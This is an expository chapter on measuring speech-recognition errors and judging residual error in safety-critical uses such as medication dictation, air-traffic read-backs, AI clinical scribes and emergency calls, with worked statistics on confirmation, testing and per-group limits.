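*PiDA* estimates the cost of different recognition errors separately. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *PiDA*, transcribed about 3,000 Vietnamese recordings with two recognisers and translated both the transcripts and the correct text into English. They scored each translation by its translation edit rate (TER), the number of edits needed to reach the reference translation relative to its length. The rise in TER when the recogniser's text replaces the correct text is the damage due to recognition errors. They modelled it as

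$$\Delta\mathrm{TER} = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \gamma A + u_j + \varepsilon$$

Here xᵢ is the number of errors of type i divided by the length of the sentence, A identifies the recogniser, u_j allows for some sentences being harder to translate than others, and ε is the variation the model doesn't explain. The table gives each βᵢ with its standard error, and the predicted rise in TER from one error of type i in a 20-word sentence.

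| Error | Example | Coefficient | Rise in TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing word | | 134.0 ± 11.5 | 6.7 points |
| Extra word | | 127.5 ± 2.5 | 6.4 points |
| Wrong vowel | sau (after) → sao (star) | 97.7 ± 7.5 | 4.9 points |
| Wrong tone | ma (ghost) → mà (but) | 79.1 ± 14.3 | 4.0 points |
| Wrong consonant | sử (history) → xử (execute) | 71.8 ± 8.1 | 3.6 points |
| Foreign word respelled | feet → phit | 58.8 ± 5.7 | 2.9 points |
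| Unrelated word | | 23.2 ± 14.0 | 1.2 points |

Missing and extra words clearly do more harm than the other errors, but the difference between vowel and tone errors is within the uncertainty. Unrelated words do surprisingly little harm. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that some of them are alignment mistakes, in which case the model may have attributed their harm to missing or extra words nearby.

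The total damage also depends on how often each error occurs. Multiplying each error type's coefficient by its count, and ignoring sentence length, gives a rough comparison. For the more accurate recogniser (8.6% WER), respelled foreign words did about 1.5 times as much damage as wrong vowels, tones and consonants together. For the weaker one (15.3% WER), the three sound errors together did about 1.6 times as much damage as the respelled words. A developer would therefore have different priorities for the two systems.

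TER shares WER's weakness of counting every edit equally. A translation that loses "not" is only one edit away from the correct one. The regression shows which errors change the most words in the translation, but those may not be the errors that mislead the reader most.

### One transcript, several health scores

Transcript errors can also make the program that reads the transcript less consistent. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave language models transcripts of 111 people talking about their daily lives during a Covid lockdown. Each model estimated the speaker's anxiety and depression scores on a standard questionnaire, each on a scale from 0 to 21. For each person, the researchers used one human transcript and three Whisper transcripts, and ran every model three times on each.

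The intraclass correlation measures how consistent scores are across runs, and is close to 1 when scores differ much more between people than between runs. For Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B, it stayed between 0.89 and 0.96 with every transcript. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.75 to 0.36 for anxiety and from 0.82 to 0.38 for depression when the small Whisper model's transcripts replaced the human ones.

Each Whisper model transcribed the recordings only once, so its transcripts were the same in all three runs. The extra variation came from random sampling in Llama, so repeating only the recognition step would not have revealed it. The small Whisper model had a WER of 10.1% and the largest had 8.6%, a range too narrow to show that 10% is a threshold.

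Llama's estimates based on Whisper's transcripts differed from those based on human transcripts by up to 2.1 points on average. On this questionnaire, 0 to 7 is normal, 8 to 10 is borderline and 11 or more is clinical, so a two-point change can move someone into another category.

The study also suggests that leaving out "um" can affect a system's output. Whisper dropped many hesitations, and Phi-4 tended to treat "erm" as a sign of anxiety. The correlation between Phi-4's output and the questionnaire's anxiety score was 0.469 with human transcripts and 0.503 with the small Whisper model's. Loweimi and colleagues conclude that Whisper's deletions helped Phi-4 by removing a misleading cue. But the correlation was only 0.430 with the largest Whisper model, and with 111 speakers, differences of this size could easily be chance.

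### Measures that take consequences into account

Slot error rate applies the WER formula to values instead of words:

$$\text{slot error rate} = \frac{S_{\text{slot}} + D_{\text{slot}} + I_{\text{slot}}}{N_{\text{slot}}}$$

Slot error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra slots divided by the number of slots in the reference. Entity recall is a simpler measure, the share of names or other important terms that the transcript gets right. Both catch errors that barely affect WER. Speech Technology's *The Proper Noun Problem in Speech Recognition* gives the example of a dictated article about northern Japan in which "Ainu", the name of an indigenous people, became "I knew".

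Errors in names can have little effect on WER. In the English dictations that Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) studied in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Deepgram's recogniser wrote 81.4% of name words correctly, compared with 91.1% of other words. Names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words, so the gap added about 0.2 percentage points to its WER. Slot error rate and entity recall don't count a dropped "not", because every value is still correct.

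An utterance-level error rate is the share of utterances in which the transcript changes the meaning. It counts a dropped "not" as an error but excludes a dropped "um". However, it weights all significant errors equally, so an agent that should send 15 dollars is scored the same whether it sends 50 or 15,000.

Semantic distance replaces this yes-or-no decision with a scale. A language model turns the reference and the transcript into vectors r and h, and the distance depends on the angle between them:

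$$d = 1 - \frac{r \cdot h}{\lVert r \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert}$$

Bañeras-Roux and colleagues give the example of a recogniser that transcribes "Patrick" as "playing" or as "Patricia". Both errors raise WER by the same amount, but semantic distance should be greater for "playing". If the user wants to call Patrick, though, "Patricia" is arguably the worse error, because the phone may find a Patricia in the address book and call her. Semantic distance may also be too small to reveal the dropped "not", because the sentences with and without it share nearly all their words.

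A variant called EmbER keeps the WER formula but counts a substitution as 0.1 of an error if the vectors of the two words are similar enough. It would probably count "fifty" as only 0.1 of an error when the speaker said "fifteen". In the French experiment by Bañeras-Roux and colleagues, EmbER correlated with WER at 0.97, so it added little new information, while semantic distance correlated with WER at 0.72.

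Task success comes closest to what the user cares about. It is the share of attempts that end with the right result, such as the right card cancelled. But an agent can also fail when it has a perfect transcript. To isolate the recogniser's part, a tester can run the same n tasks with the reference text and with the recogniser's output:

$$\Delta_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^{\text{reference}} - s_i^{\text{recogniser}}\right)$$

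where s is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because the agent may itself vary from run to run, each version needs several runs. Task success misses errors that happen not to matter in the test. In the last row below, the recogniser got the card number wrong, but the agent wasn't supposed to cancel anything anyway.

| Transcript | WER | Slot error rate | Meaning changed | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
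| do not cancel card four | 17% | 0% | no | no action, as intended |
| um do cancel card four | 17% | 0% | yes | agent cancels card four |
| um do not cancel card for | 17% | 100% | yes | no action, as intended |

### Names, numbers and codes on the phone

The mu-bench collection, used earlier to compare repeated submissions, was designed to measure this kind of error. Native speakers made 250 calls to an AI banking agent from their own phones, wherever they happened to be. They played fictional customers who were frustrated, polite, casual or overly detailed. The agent asked for information such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. One annotator transcribed each call and another checked the transcript.

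To score a transcript, Li and Ray first have a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, rewrite it in the format of the reference. "ashley.brown@email.com" then matches "Ashley dot Brown at email dot com". The same model gives the result a score of 1 for a significant error, 2 for a minor one and 3 for none. An error is significant if it changes the meaning of the utterance or makes it incoherent, or if any part of a requested value is misspelled. The utterance error rate (UER) is

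$$\mathrm{UER} = \frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{e_1}{n_1} + \frac{e_2}{n_2} + \cdots + \frac{e_5}{n_5}\right)$$

where nₖ is the number of utterances in language k and eₖ is the number of those with a significant error, so each of the five languages has equal weight. The table gives the results for complete audio files. The last column covers only the 1,706 utterances in which callers supplied a value that the agent was collecting.

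| Service | All | English | Mandarin | Requested values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chirp-3 | 11.9% | 3.2% | 32.9% | 17.7% |
| Microsoft Azure Speech | 17.0% | 2.8% | 31.2% | 20.1% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 17.3% | 4.8% | 34.8% | 16.6% |
| xAI Grok STT | 26.0% | 5.8% | 42.5% | 27.2% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Mini Transcribe | 27.2% | 4.0% | 51.2% | 34.7% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 28.0% | 3.9% | 52.7% | 34.0% |

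On average, utterances with requested values had a lower WER than the rest, 15.0% against 18.7%, but a much higher UER, 28.6% against 17.0%. The higher UER follows partly from the definition, since a single wrong character in a name or code counts as significant, whereas many wrong words in ordinary conversation leave the meaning intact. A recogniser that gets 2% of digits wrong will make an error in 18% of ten-digit numbers, if the errors are independent.

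UER matched human ratings much better than WER did. On 1,847 rated transcripts, UER's Cohen's κ with the raters was 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Treating any remaining word difference as an error gave a κ of 0.53, and the best WER threshold gave 0.67. The language model used for UER still missed 24% of the errors that people called significant, and 14% of the errors it flagged were false alarms. Smaller language models missed about 40% of the significant errors.

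Rewriting towards the reference can also hide errors. In the human-rated sample, it removed 12 of 263 significant errors. Li and Ray deliberately accept some loss like this. For instance, they don't want to count it as an error when a recogniser writes the name Yǔfán with 宇 instead of 羽, because the two characters sound the same. That is a fair way to judge the recogniser, but a bank that searches for customers by their written names may still fail to find the account.

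Utterances from one call share a speaker and a phone line, so they aren't independent. To test the ranking, Li and Ray drew 250 whole conversations at random, with replacement, and recalculated every UER. They did this 10,000 times and counted how often each pair of services changed order. Resampling single utterances would make the ranking look too certain. With about 17 utterances per call and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the true variance would be 1 + 16 × 0.1 = 2.6 times the variance calculated by assuming independence.

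The comparison had nine entries, including three services tested on streamed audio. Of the 36 pairs of entries, 32 had a statistically reliable order. Azure and ElevenLabs were one of the four pairs that did not. This order is based on the average over five languages and is weak evidence of the order in any one of them. In English, Azure and Google differ by about three utterances out of 817.

### Different failures behind the same WER

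A developer can't tell from a single UER what to fix. Mansoor and colleagues sorted dictation errors into four levels by where in the system they appear, and used a fixed rule to detect each type of error. The table gives one example for each level.

| Level | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The ending is cut off | At least the last three words are missing |
| Output formatting | The text is in the wrong script | Most letters belong to another writing system |
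| Language handling | One language in a bilingual recording disappears | The transcript has under 20% of that language's words |
| Before the model | The app discards quiet speech | The app never sent the audio |

In one test, eleven systems transcribed streamed recordings. On English read aloud in a quiet room, Zoom had a word error rate (WER) of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had one of 7.3%. On whispered English, Zoom's WER was 34.7% and GPT-Live-Transcribe's was 8.8%. Zoom's was higher mainly because it left out 28% of the words. The test had only one English speaker and 16 whispered recordings, but Zoom also did worse on recordings of 107 speakers whispering a well-known passage, with a WER of 25.0% compared with 2.1% for GPT-Live-Transcribe.

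Systems with similar WERs on whispered speech can make different errors. AssemblyAI's newer model had a WER of 30.5%, close to Zoom's, but it cut off the endings of four of the 16 recordings, while Zoom cut off none. Four recordings are too few for a firm comparison. A cut-off ending leaves no visible gap in the transcript, so a condition at the end of an instruction can be lost without the user noticing.

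Some speech was lost before the audio reached the recogniser. When Mansoor and colleagues used a voice activity detector to remove apparent silence before Whisper transcribed the audio, WER on whispered speech was 51.4%, compared with 10.1% without the detector. Such detectors greatly reduce hallucinations, as described earlier, but a badly adjusted one can discard real speech.

Language settings had a similar effect. With only English selected, Google's Gemini, Deepgram and the researchers' own installation of Whisper lost the non-English part of 86% to 99% of bilingual recordings, compared with 33% to 46% with both languages selected.

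Whether some differences count as errors depends on what the transcript is for. Speakers repeat and correct themselves, so the researchers made two reference transcripts, one of the message the speaker meant to send and one of the words spoken. Against the intended message, Gemini's WER fell from 6.9% to 3.9% with a setting that removes fillers and self-corrections. Against the spoken words, its WER was 3.7% without the setting and 4.6% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. The setting would suit someone dictating an email better than a clinician who wants to count hesitations.

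### When a low WER reflects the benchmark

All these measures except task success compare the transcript with a reference, and the reference can be wrong. Lebryk and colleagues measured how often 11 models reproduced known mistakes in the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings, instead of writing what the speaker said. The six models with the lowest WER reproduced the mistakes in 18% to 30% of cases, and the other five in at most 10%.

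They also silenced numbers in the recordings, so a faithful recogniser could only guess them from context. Some models wrote the correct number more often than they did on comparable new recordings. On LibriSpeech, the best models recovered about 40% of the silenced numbers. In another test, several models switched between spellings such as "Mr" and "Mister" to match each benchmark's convention, though the two sound identical.

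The models could still transcribe words that they left out of longer recordings. VoxPopuli's references omit opening courtesies such as "thank you, Mr President", and six models almost always omitted them too. When Lebryk and colleagues cut the recording down to the courtesy alone, those models transcribed it 67% to 100% of the time. Adding eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of a recording also made most of them copy fewer of the reference errors, with Cohere's Transcribe reproducing 6% instead of 30%.

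The researchers don't know how training produced this behaviour. Having the same parliamentary speakers in the training and test data made no clear difference. In three models, including Transcribe, the researchers removed a pattern of internal activity linked to the copying. The transcripts became more accurate, with WER against corrected references falling by 25% to 40%, but the official WER, which is measured against the original references, rose.

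Copied reference errors affect robustness tests that add noise or echo to public recordings. With white noise at an SNR of 10 dB, the rate of copied errors fell from 22% to 3% for Nvidia's Canary-Qwen but stayed at 29% for Transcribe. If 3% of reference words are wrong, this drop adds roughly 0.03 × (0.22 − 0.03), or 0.6 percentage points, to Canary-Qwen's measured WER, even if it recognizes every word as well as before. The noise would then seem to harm Canary-Qwen more than Transcribe, partly because Transcribe kept copying the mistakes. An extra 0.6 points hardly matters when noise raises the WER by 20 points, but it could change the order of the leading models in mild noise.

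## How should residual error be judged where safety depends on it?

A recogniser that takes down drug doses in a hospital will sooner or later get one wrong, however well it scores in tests, and the person checking the transcript will sometimes miss the mistake. Whether this residual error is acceptable depends on how often a critical error occurs, how often it goes unnoticed, whether someone can still undo the action, and how bad the harm is. Multiplying the four gives the expected harm per command:

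$$H = p_{\text{error}} \times p_{\text{unnoticed}} \times p_{\text{not undone}} \times h$$

Here p_unnoticed is the share of critical errors that nobody notices before the system acts, p_not undone is the share of those that nobody reverses in time, and h is the average harm from the errors that remain.

Suppose the recogniser transcribes one dose in 200 incorrectly, and a nurse who checks the screen catches 90% of the errors. That leaves one dose in 2,000 wrong, or about one a week on a ward that gives 300 doses a day. If a pharmacist stops three quarters of those, the rate falls to one in 8,000, and a wrong dose reaches a patient about once a month. That rate may be tolerable for vitamin tablets but probably not for morphine.

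A more accurate recogniser doesn't necessarily make the ward safer. Say that 80% of the misheard doses are absurd amounts, which the nurse always catches, and 20% are plausible ones, which she catches half the time. Overall she catches 90%. A stronger language model might remove all the absurd amounts, cutting the recogniser's errors from one in 200 to one in 1,000. But the nurse would then catch only half of them, so one dose in 2,000 would still be wrong after her check, the same as before.

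### Estimating the risk at airports

Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' radio instructions so that the controllers can hear any mistake. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues explain in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* that Annex 11 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) requires pilots to read back the safety-related parts of an instruction. Controllers have to identify and correct any errors. As they describe it, the rule requires this check but does not set a maximum error rate.

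Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, estimated how often read-back errors lead to runway incursions, in which an aircraft is on a runway without authorisation, at US airport towers. They cite studies from the 1990s in which pilots made an error in at most 1% of read-backs and controllers failed to correct 40% of those errors. Another analysis attributed 129 runway incursions over six years to uncorrected read-back errors. Assuming one read-back error per hour on each of two frequencies at about 500 towers, Chen and colleagues estimated one incursion for every 163,000 uncorrected errors, or every 40.7 million commands.

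The result depends heavily on its assumptions. It holds only if every tower is busy 24 hours a day, and if the average were 16 hours, the risk per error would be one and a half times as high. Chen and colleagues also mention a more recent study of controllers who handle aircraft approaching and leaving airports, which found that 6% of read-backs contained errors and that 92% of those errors went uncorrected. That means about 5.5% of read-backs contained an uncorrected error, compared with 0.4% in the older studies. Different methods may explain much of this 14-fold gap. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) also gives a wide range for communication errors in general, from one transmission in 100 to one in 16.

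Very few uncorrected errors end in an incursion, partly because a pilot who misspeaks may still have understood the instruction. Software that acts on a transcript has only the transcript, so if it contains the wrong runway or the wrong dose, the software uses it.

### Why reading back can't reveal a homophone

A voice assistant can also read a command back aloud before acting on it. This catches many errors, but it can't catch exact homophones, however carefully the user listens. If the user says "call Sara" and the transcript contains "Sarah", the assistant asks "Call Sarah?", and the user hears the right name and agrees.

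A display solves the problem if the user looks at it and knows the spelling. If there is no screen, the assistant can spell the name or describe the entry, for example "your colleague Sara in Leeds". The description also helps a user who doesn't know how Sara spells her name. For near-homophones such as "fifteen" and "fifty", the assistant can make the difference much easier to hear by reading the digits separately ("one five").

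Transcription can fail even when the speaker spells a word aloud. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* describes a patient who correctly spelled "radio" backwards in a test of concentration. The transcript contained only three of the five letters, so someone who read it without the recording might have thought the patient had failed.

The recogniser can also get the user's yes or no wrong. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical studies, reports that systems from Google and Amazon misrecognised sounds such as "mm-hm" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no) in over 90% of cases, mostly by dropping or distorting them. An assistant that needs a reliable answer should ask for a distinctive word or a button press.

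van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025), in *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, found errors in other short answers. They recorded ten Dutch people aged 65 or over talking to a chatbot that asks about health and frailty. The best of eight models, Whisper large-v3, had a WER of 6% on normalised text, compared with 3% on recordings of older people reading aloud. But one faster version of Whisper turned "again too complicated" into the Dutch for "yes it is very well". In a health questionnaire, that would record the opposite of what the person said, and nothing about the transcript would look wrong.

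The 6% may understate Whisper large-v3's error rate, because the reference transcripts were corrected versions of its own output. The sample also contained only 199 segments, totalling just over 11 minutes of speech. Still, the results show why developers need to test with the people who will use the system. A version of Whisper trained further on older Dutch speakers had a WER of 14%, even though it might seem the safer choice.

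### What reviewers catch in medical notes

Some of the best measurements of how many errors human reviewers catch come from medicine. For *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues studied 217 notes that doctors at two US health organisations dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own transcript of the recording. Two doctors then judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly affect the patient's care.

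| Version | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists reduced clinically significant errors by 91%, close to the 90% in the example of the ward. The doctors removed only about half of the rest. Some of the errors they missed were hard to spot. One doctor dictated that a patient should take the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed, and the signed note left out "as needed". The prescription still looked normal without those words. But some doctors seem to have only skimmed their notes, because 16 signed notes still contained the marks that transcriptionists put in for unintelligible words.

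The software is now old, so its error rate is weak evidence about current recognisers, but the types of error are still informative. Only 28 of the software's 8,161 errors were exact homophones, such as "cereal" for "serial", and one homophone error remained in the signed notes. Missing words were much more common, making up 133 of the 328 errors in the signed notes. A reviewer can often see that "cereal" is wrong, but has to remember or replay the dictation to notice a missing word.

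People make errors without speech recognition too. In an earlier study, the same researchers found 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes, slightly more than in the signed dictations. For professional transcribers, *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites WERs of 5.1% to 5.9% on one collection of telephone calls and 6.8% to 11.3% on another. On a third set, the WER was 4.1% to 4.5% for very careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription. But 95% of the disagreements between very careful transcribers were judgement calls, such as how to write contractions and hesitations. So a recogniser could match the human WER while making far more errors in names and doses.

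### AI scribes and unedited drafts

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to the consultation and draft the note. This adds another source of error, because a language model selects what goes in the note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a trial in which 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. The doctors found omissions in 18% of the rated notes and statements that nobody had made in 11.5%. In 5.3%, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for the patient to take aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not planned.

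The supplier's records for 960 notes show that doctors left 14.9% unedited. If those drafts were as likely as the others to contain a serious error, about 0.8% of all notes, or some 60 out of 7,545, would have entered the record with one. The true figure could be lower if doctors left drafts unedited because they had checked them and found them correct, or higher if doctors who edited a note still missed the serious error. The doctors were volunteers rating their own notes, usually within hours, and may have forgotten some of what the scribe left out.

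Other studies of scribes found similar errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in all six products it compared. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that also used video got 46 of 2,160 items (about 2%) wrong in simulated medication histories. Its errors included eight drug names and a prawn allergy, which it recorded as no known allergy. Doctors interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* also reported drafts that assigned statements to the wrong person. One draft gave a patient their spouse's transplant history, an error the scribe could make even if it transcribed every word correctly.

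### A second listener for controllers

Controllers handling long-distance ("en-route") flights notice 90% of read-back errors, tower controllers 63% and approach controllers 50%, according to earlier studies that Helmke and colleagues cite. The European HAAWAII project therefore developed software that transcribes both sides of the conversation, extracts the instructions and warns the controller if they don't match.

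On real recordings from Iceland's en-route airspace, the software detected 81% of read-back errors. En-route controllers miss only 10% by themselves, but the software could still catch some of those. If the software's misses were independent of the controllers' misses, both would miss 1.9% of errors (10% × 19%). The real figure is probably higher, because noisy or hurried transmissions are hard for both controllers and software.

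False alarms are a bigger obstacle. In trials with six controllers who staged difficult errors, the software detected 80% of these errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. But CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, lists an 82% detection rate with a 67% false alarm rate among the project's main results. The project had aimed for fewer than 10% false alarms.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common errors are. Suppose the trials had 1,000 exchanges, half with an error. The software would catch 400 errors and raise about 49 false alarms, so 11% of its alarms would be false. In real traffic, only 1% to 2% of utterances contain a read-back error. With 15 errors in 1,000 exchanges, the same software would catch 12 and raise about 97 false alarms, so 89% of its alarms would be false. Helmke and colleagues warn that controllers would probably start to ignore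 such a system.

Better speech recognition would prevent only some of the errors in extracting pilots' commands. The recogniser had a WER of 10.4% on pilots' speech in Icelandic air traffic, and the project's rule-based software extracted 71.3% of their commands correctly. It extracted 88.3% from error-free transcripts, so perfect recognition would recover about 17 of the missing 29 percentage points. The rest would need better interpretation, because pilots often shorten what they say and even a correct transcript can be ambiguous.

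Call signs need particular attention because an error could assign an instruction to the wrong aircraft. *The Airbus Air Traffic Control speech recognition 2018 challenge* (Pellegrini, Farinas and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best team had a WER of 7.62% and a call-sign F1 score of 82.41%. In *Improving callsign recognition with air-surveillance data in air-traffic communication* (2021), a baseline system with a WER of 28.0% got only 41.3% of call signs completely right. The HAAWAII software used surveillance data to list the aircraft in the area, and extracted 88.4% of the call signs that Icelandic pilots used. But it got 5.8% wrong, and about a tenth of the aircraft in the recordings were missing from the list.

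Language models may improve the comparison step. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, report that their system classified 91.05% of exchanges correctly, including types it had not seen in training, and corrected 96.63% of faulty read-backs. They used written, partly synthetic dialogues, so a speech recogniser would add further errors.

### Emergency calls and ambulances

In an emergency there is little time to check a transcript, and the sound is often poor. In *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025) mixed 99 synthetic German dialogues with four kinds of noise at five levels and measured the WER of six systems on all words and on medical terms alone. At an SNR of 3 dB, the overall WER was 6.2 percentage points higher than at 18 dB, and the WER for medical terms was 5.7 points higher. At −2 dB, the increases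 over 18 dB were 19.6 and 16.7 points.

In the noise of a crowded public space, "oxygen mask" became "oxygen mass", which a paramedic would easily notice. But "intravenous" became "intranasal", an error that could be harder to notice because some drugs are given that way. The synthetic voices had no pain or panic, so real calls could be harder to transcribe. In another test, with 12 recognisers, *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) found that WER on whole emergency conversations did not always reflect how well a system transcribed the symptoms.

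*Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* describes commercial systems, still under investigation, that listen to emergency calls alongside the dispatcher and suggest questions. If such a system misses a symptom, the dispatcher is no worse off than without the system, unless they have come to rely on it. An error would be much more dangerous in a system that decides by itself whether to send an ambulance.

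### How much testing supports a claim

Suppose a recogniser gets through n independent trials without a critical error. At a true error rate of p, this has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that to 5% gives the highest error rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of at most one error in 1,000. With one failure, the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.7, so the same claim needs about 4,700 trials. The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the result looks good will eventually pass many systems that should fail.

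A recogniser also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is one in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. At one in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

Repeated tests of the same utterance are not independent. By the formula used earlier for correlated errors, K attempts at each of n utterances with a within-utterance correlation of ρ count as roughly

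$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nK}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. The table applies this to three tests with 3,000 trials each and no failures. The correlations are assumptions, since a test without failures can't reveal how failures cluster.

| Test | Correlation | Counts as | Upper limit on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 unrelated utterances, once each | 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30 speakers, 100 utterances each | 0.05 | 504 | 0.6% |
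| 100 utterances, 30 noise draws each | 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |

More noise draws would hardly help in the last case. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 utterances never count as more than 200 independent trials, however large K becomes. The tester needs more utterances from more speakers.

The 1,980 recordings made by Moser and colleagues have the same limitation, since they contain only 99 dialogues. With a correlation of 0.5 between recordings of the same dialogue, they would count as 189 independent trials. The researchers allowed for this by grouping the recordings by dialogue when they calculated uncertainty.

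Testing the recogniser and the human check separately can reduce the work. Directly testing the claim that at most one dose in 2,000 is wrong after the nurse's check would need 6,000 doses without an unnoticed error. With separate tests, 600 doses without any misheard dose would support an error rate of at most one in 200, and 30 errors in a row that the nurses all catch would support a catch rate of at least 90%. Together, these limits also give at most one wrong dose in 2,000, but with only about 90% confidence, because each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong.

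Real errors are too rare for the second test, so testers have to plant errors. Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, and nurses who know about the test may pay more attention than usual. Collecting real errors takes a lot of work. The HAAWAII team found 87 read-back errors in 7.7 hours of radio traffic after checking 2,000 exchanges. In a presentation to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for air traffic research, the team said this was not enough to train its system. The number is also small for testing, since a detection rate of 81% measured on 87 errors would have a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%.

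### Confirming, refusing or handing over

Asking the user to confirm a command takes time on every attempt but helps only when the command is wrong. If p is the probability of an error, q the share of errors that the user catches, L the loss from an error and t the cost of asking, confirmation pays off when

$$p\,q\,L > t$$

If the error rate is one in 200 and a confirmation question takes five seconds and catches 90% of errors, asking is worthwhile only when an error does harm equivalent to losing about 19 minutes of the user's time. By this standard, a bank transfer is worth confirming, but a request to turn on a lamp is not. For exact homophones, a spoken question has a catch rate of zero, so it is never worth asking.

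The catch rate may also fall as people get used to the question. At one error in 200, a user correctly approves 199 commands for every one that needs correcting. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, the rate of unnoticed errors would rise from one in 2,000 to one in 400. The unedited drafts and the signed notes with visible gaps suggest that people become less careful, but neither study followed the same people over time. Asking only about dangerous or doubtful commands should help keep users attentive.

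A system can also abstain, meaning it refuses to act when uncertain. If refusing 5% of dose requests caught 35% of the errors, as flagging words did in the Russian lectures, the error rate among the remaining requests would fall only from one in 200 to about one in 290. An operator could also refuse audio that is worse than the P90 elbow. But refusing has drawbacks, especially in an emergency, and these may affect speakers with accents more. The retrained Whisper model, for example, often returned an empty transcript for accented speech.

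Human review can remove far more errors, but it is slow. In Zhou and colleagues' study, transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, but took a median of about an hour and a mean of more than three and a half hours to return a note. That delay is acceptable for a discharge summary but too long for an ambulance crew. The reviewer also needs the recording, since the transcript alone may not show that a word is missing.

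Designers can often make an action easier to undo. A bank's voice agent could block a card instead of cancelling it, or hold a payment for a minute before sending it. If customers reverse half of the previously unnoticed errors in that time, harm falls by as much as it would if the recogniser made half as many critical errors.

### One threshold or separate limits

Some buyers and regulators may prefer a fixed accuracy threshold, such as a WER of at most 5%. A threshold is easy to write into a contract and lets buyers compare suppliers. It also stops a supplier from choosing a more convenient measure after seeing the results.

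The same WER can be safe in one use and dangerous in another. CORDIS's *Better automatic speech recognition for safer air traffic control* reports that a WER below 5% for controllers corresponded to a command recognition rate of just over 85%. That rate could be good enough for searching old recordings, but not for software that changes an aircraft's route by itself. A limit on the errors that matter in each use would be more useful than a limit on WER. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), for example, counts errors in amounts of money separately from WER.

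Whether residual error is acceptable can also depend on how people use the output. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered an AI scribe safe as long as someone checked each note before submission. This judgement would not apply to a clinic where doctors sign drafts without reading them.

An overall average can hide a group of speakers for whom the system works badly. If 90% of users have a WER of 4% and the other 10% have 14%, the average is 5% and the system passes. The review of clinical studies mentioned above reports that commercial systems mistranscribed or inserted filler words more often for Black speakers. Separate limits for each group would reveal such differences.

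Separate limits require a lot of testing, however. Showing an error rate of at most one in 1,000 for each of four groups takes about 12,000 independent trials in total without a failure, and small groups may not have enough speakers. A strict rule could then delay a useful system for everyone, or lead the supplier to exclude the groups it couldn't test.

On balance, the case for separate limits is stronger where errors can cause serious harm, because WER doesn't measure that harm and an average can hide who suffers it. A fixed WER threshold is still an easy way to reject poor systems before the more demanding tests. If an operator can't find enough speakers from some group, it can begin with a display and a human check for all users. It can then remove the human check only when records from real use show that critical errors are rare enough in every group.
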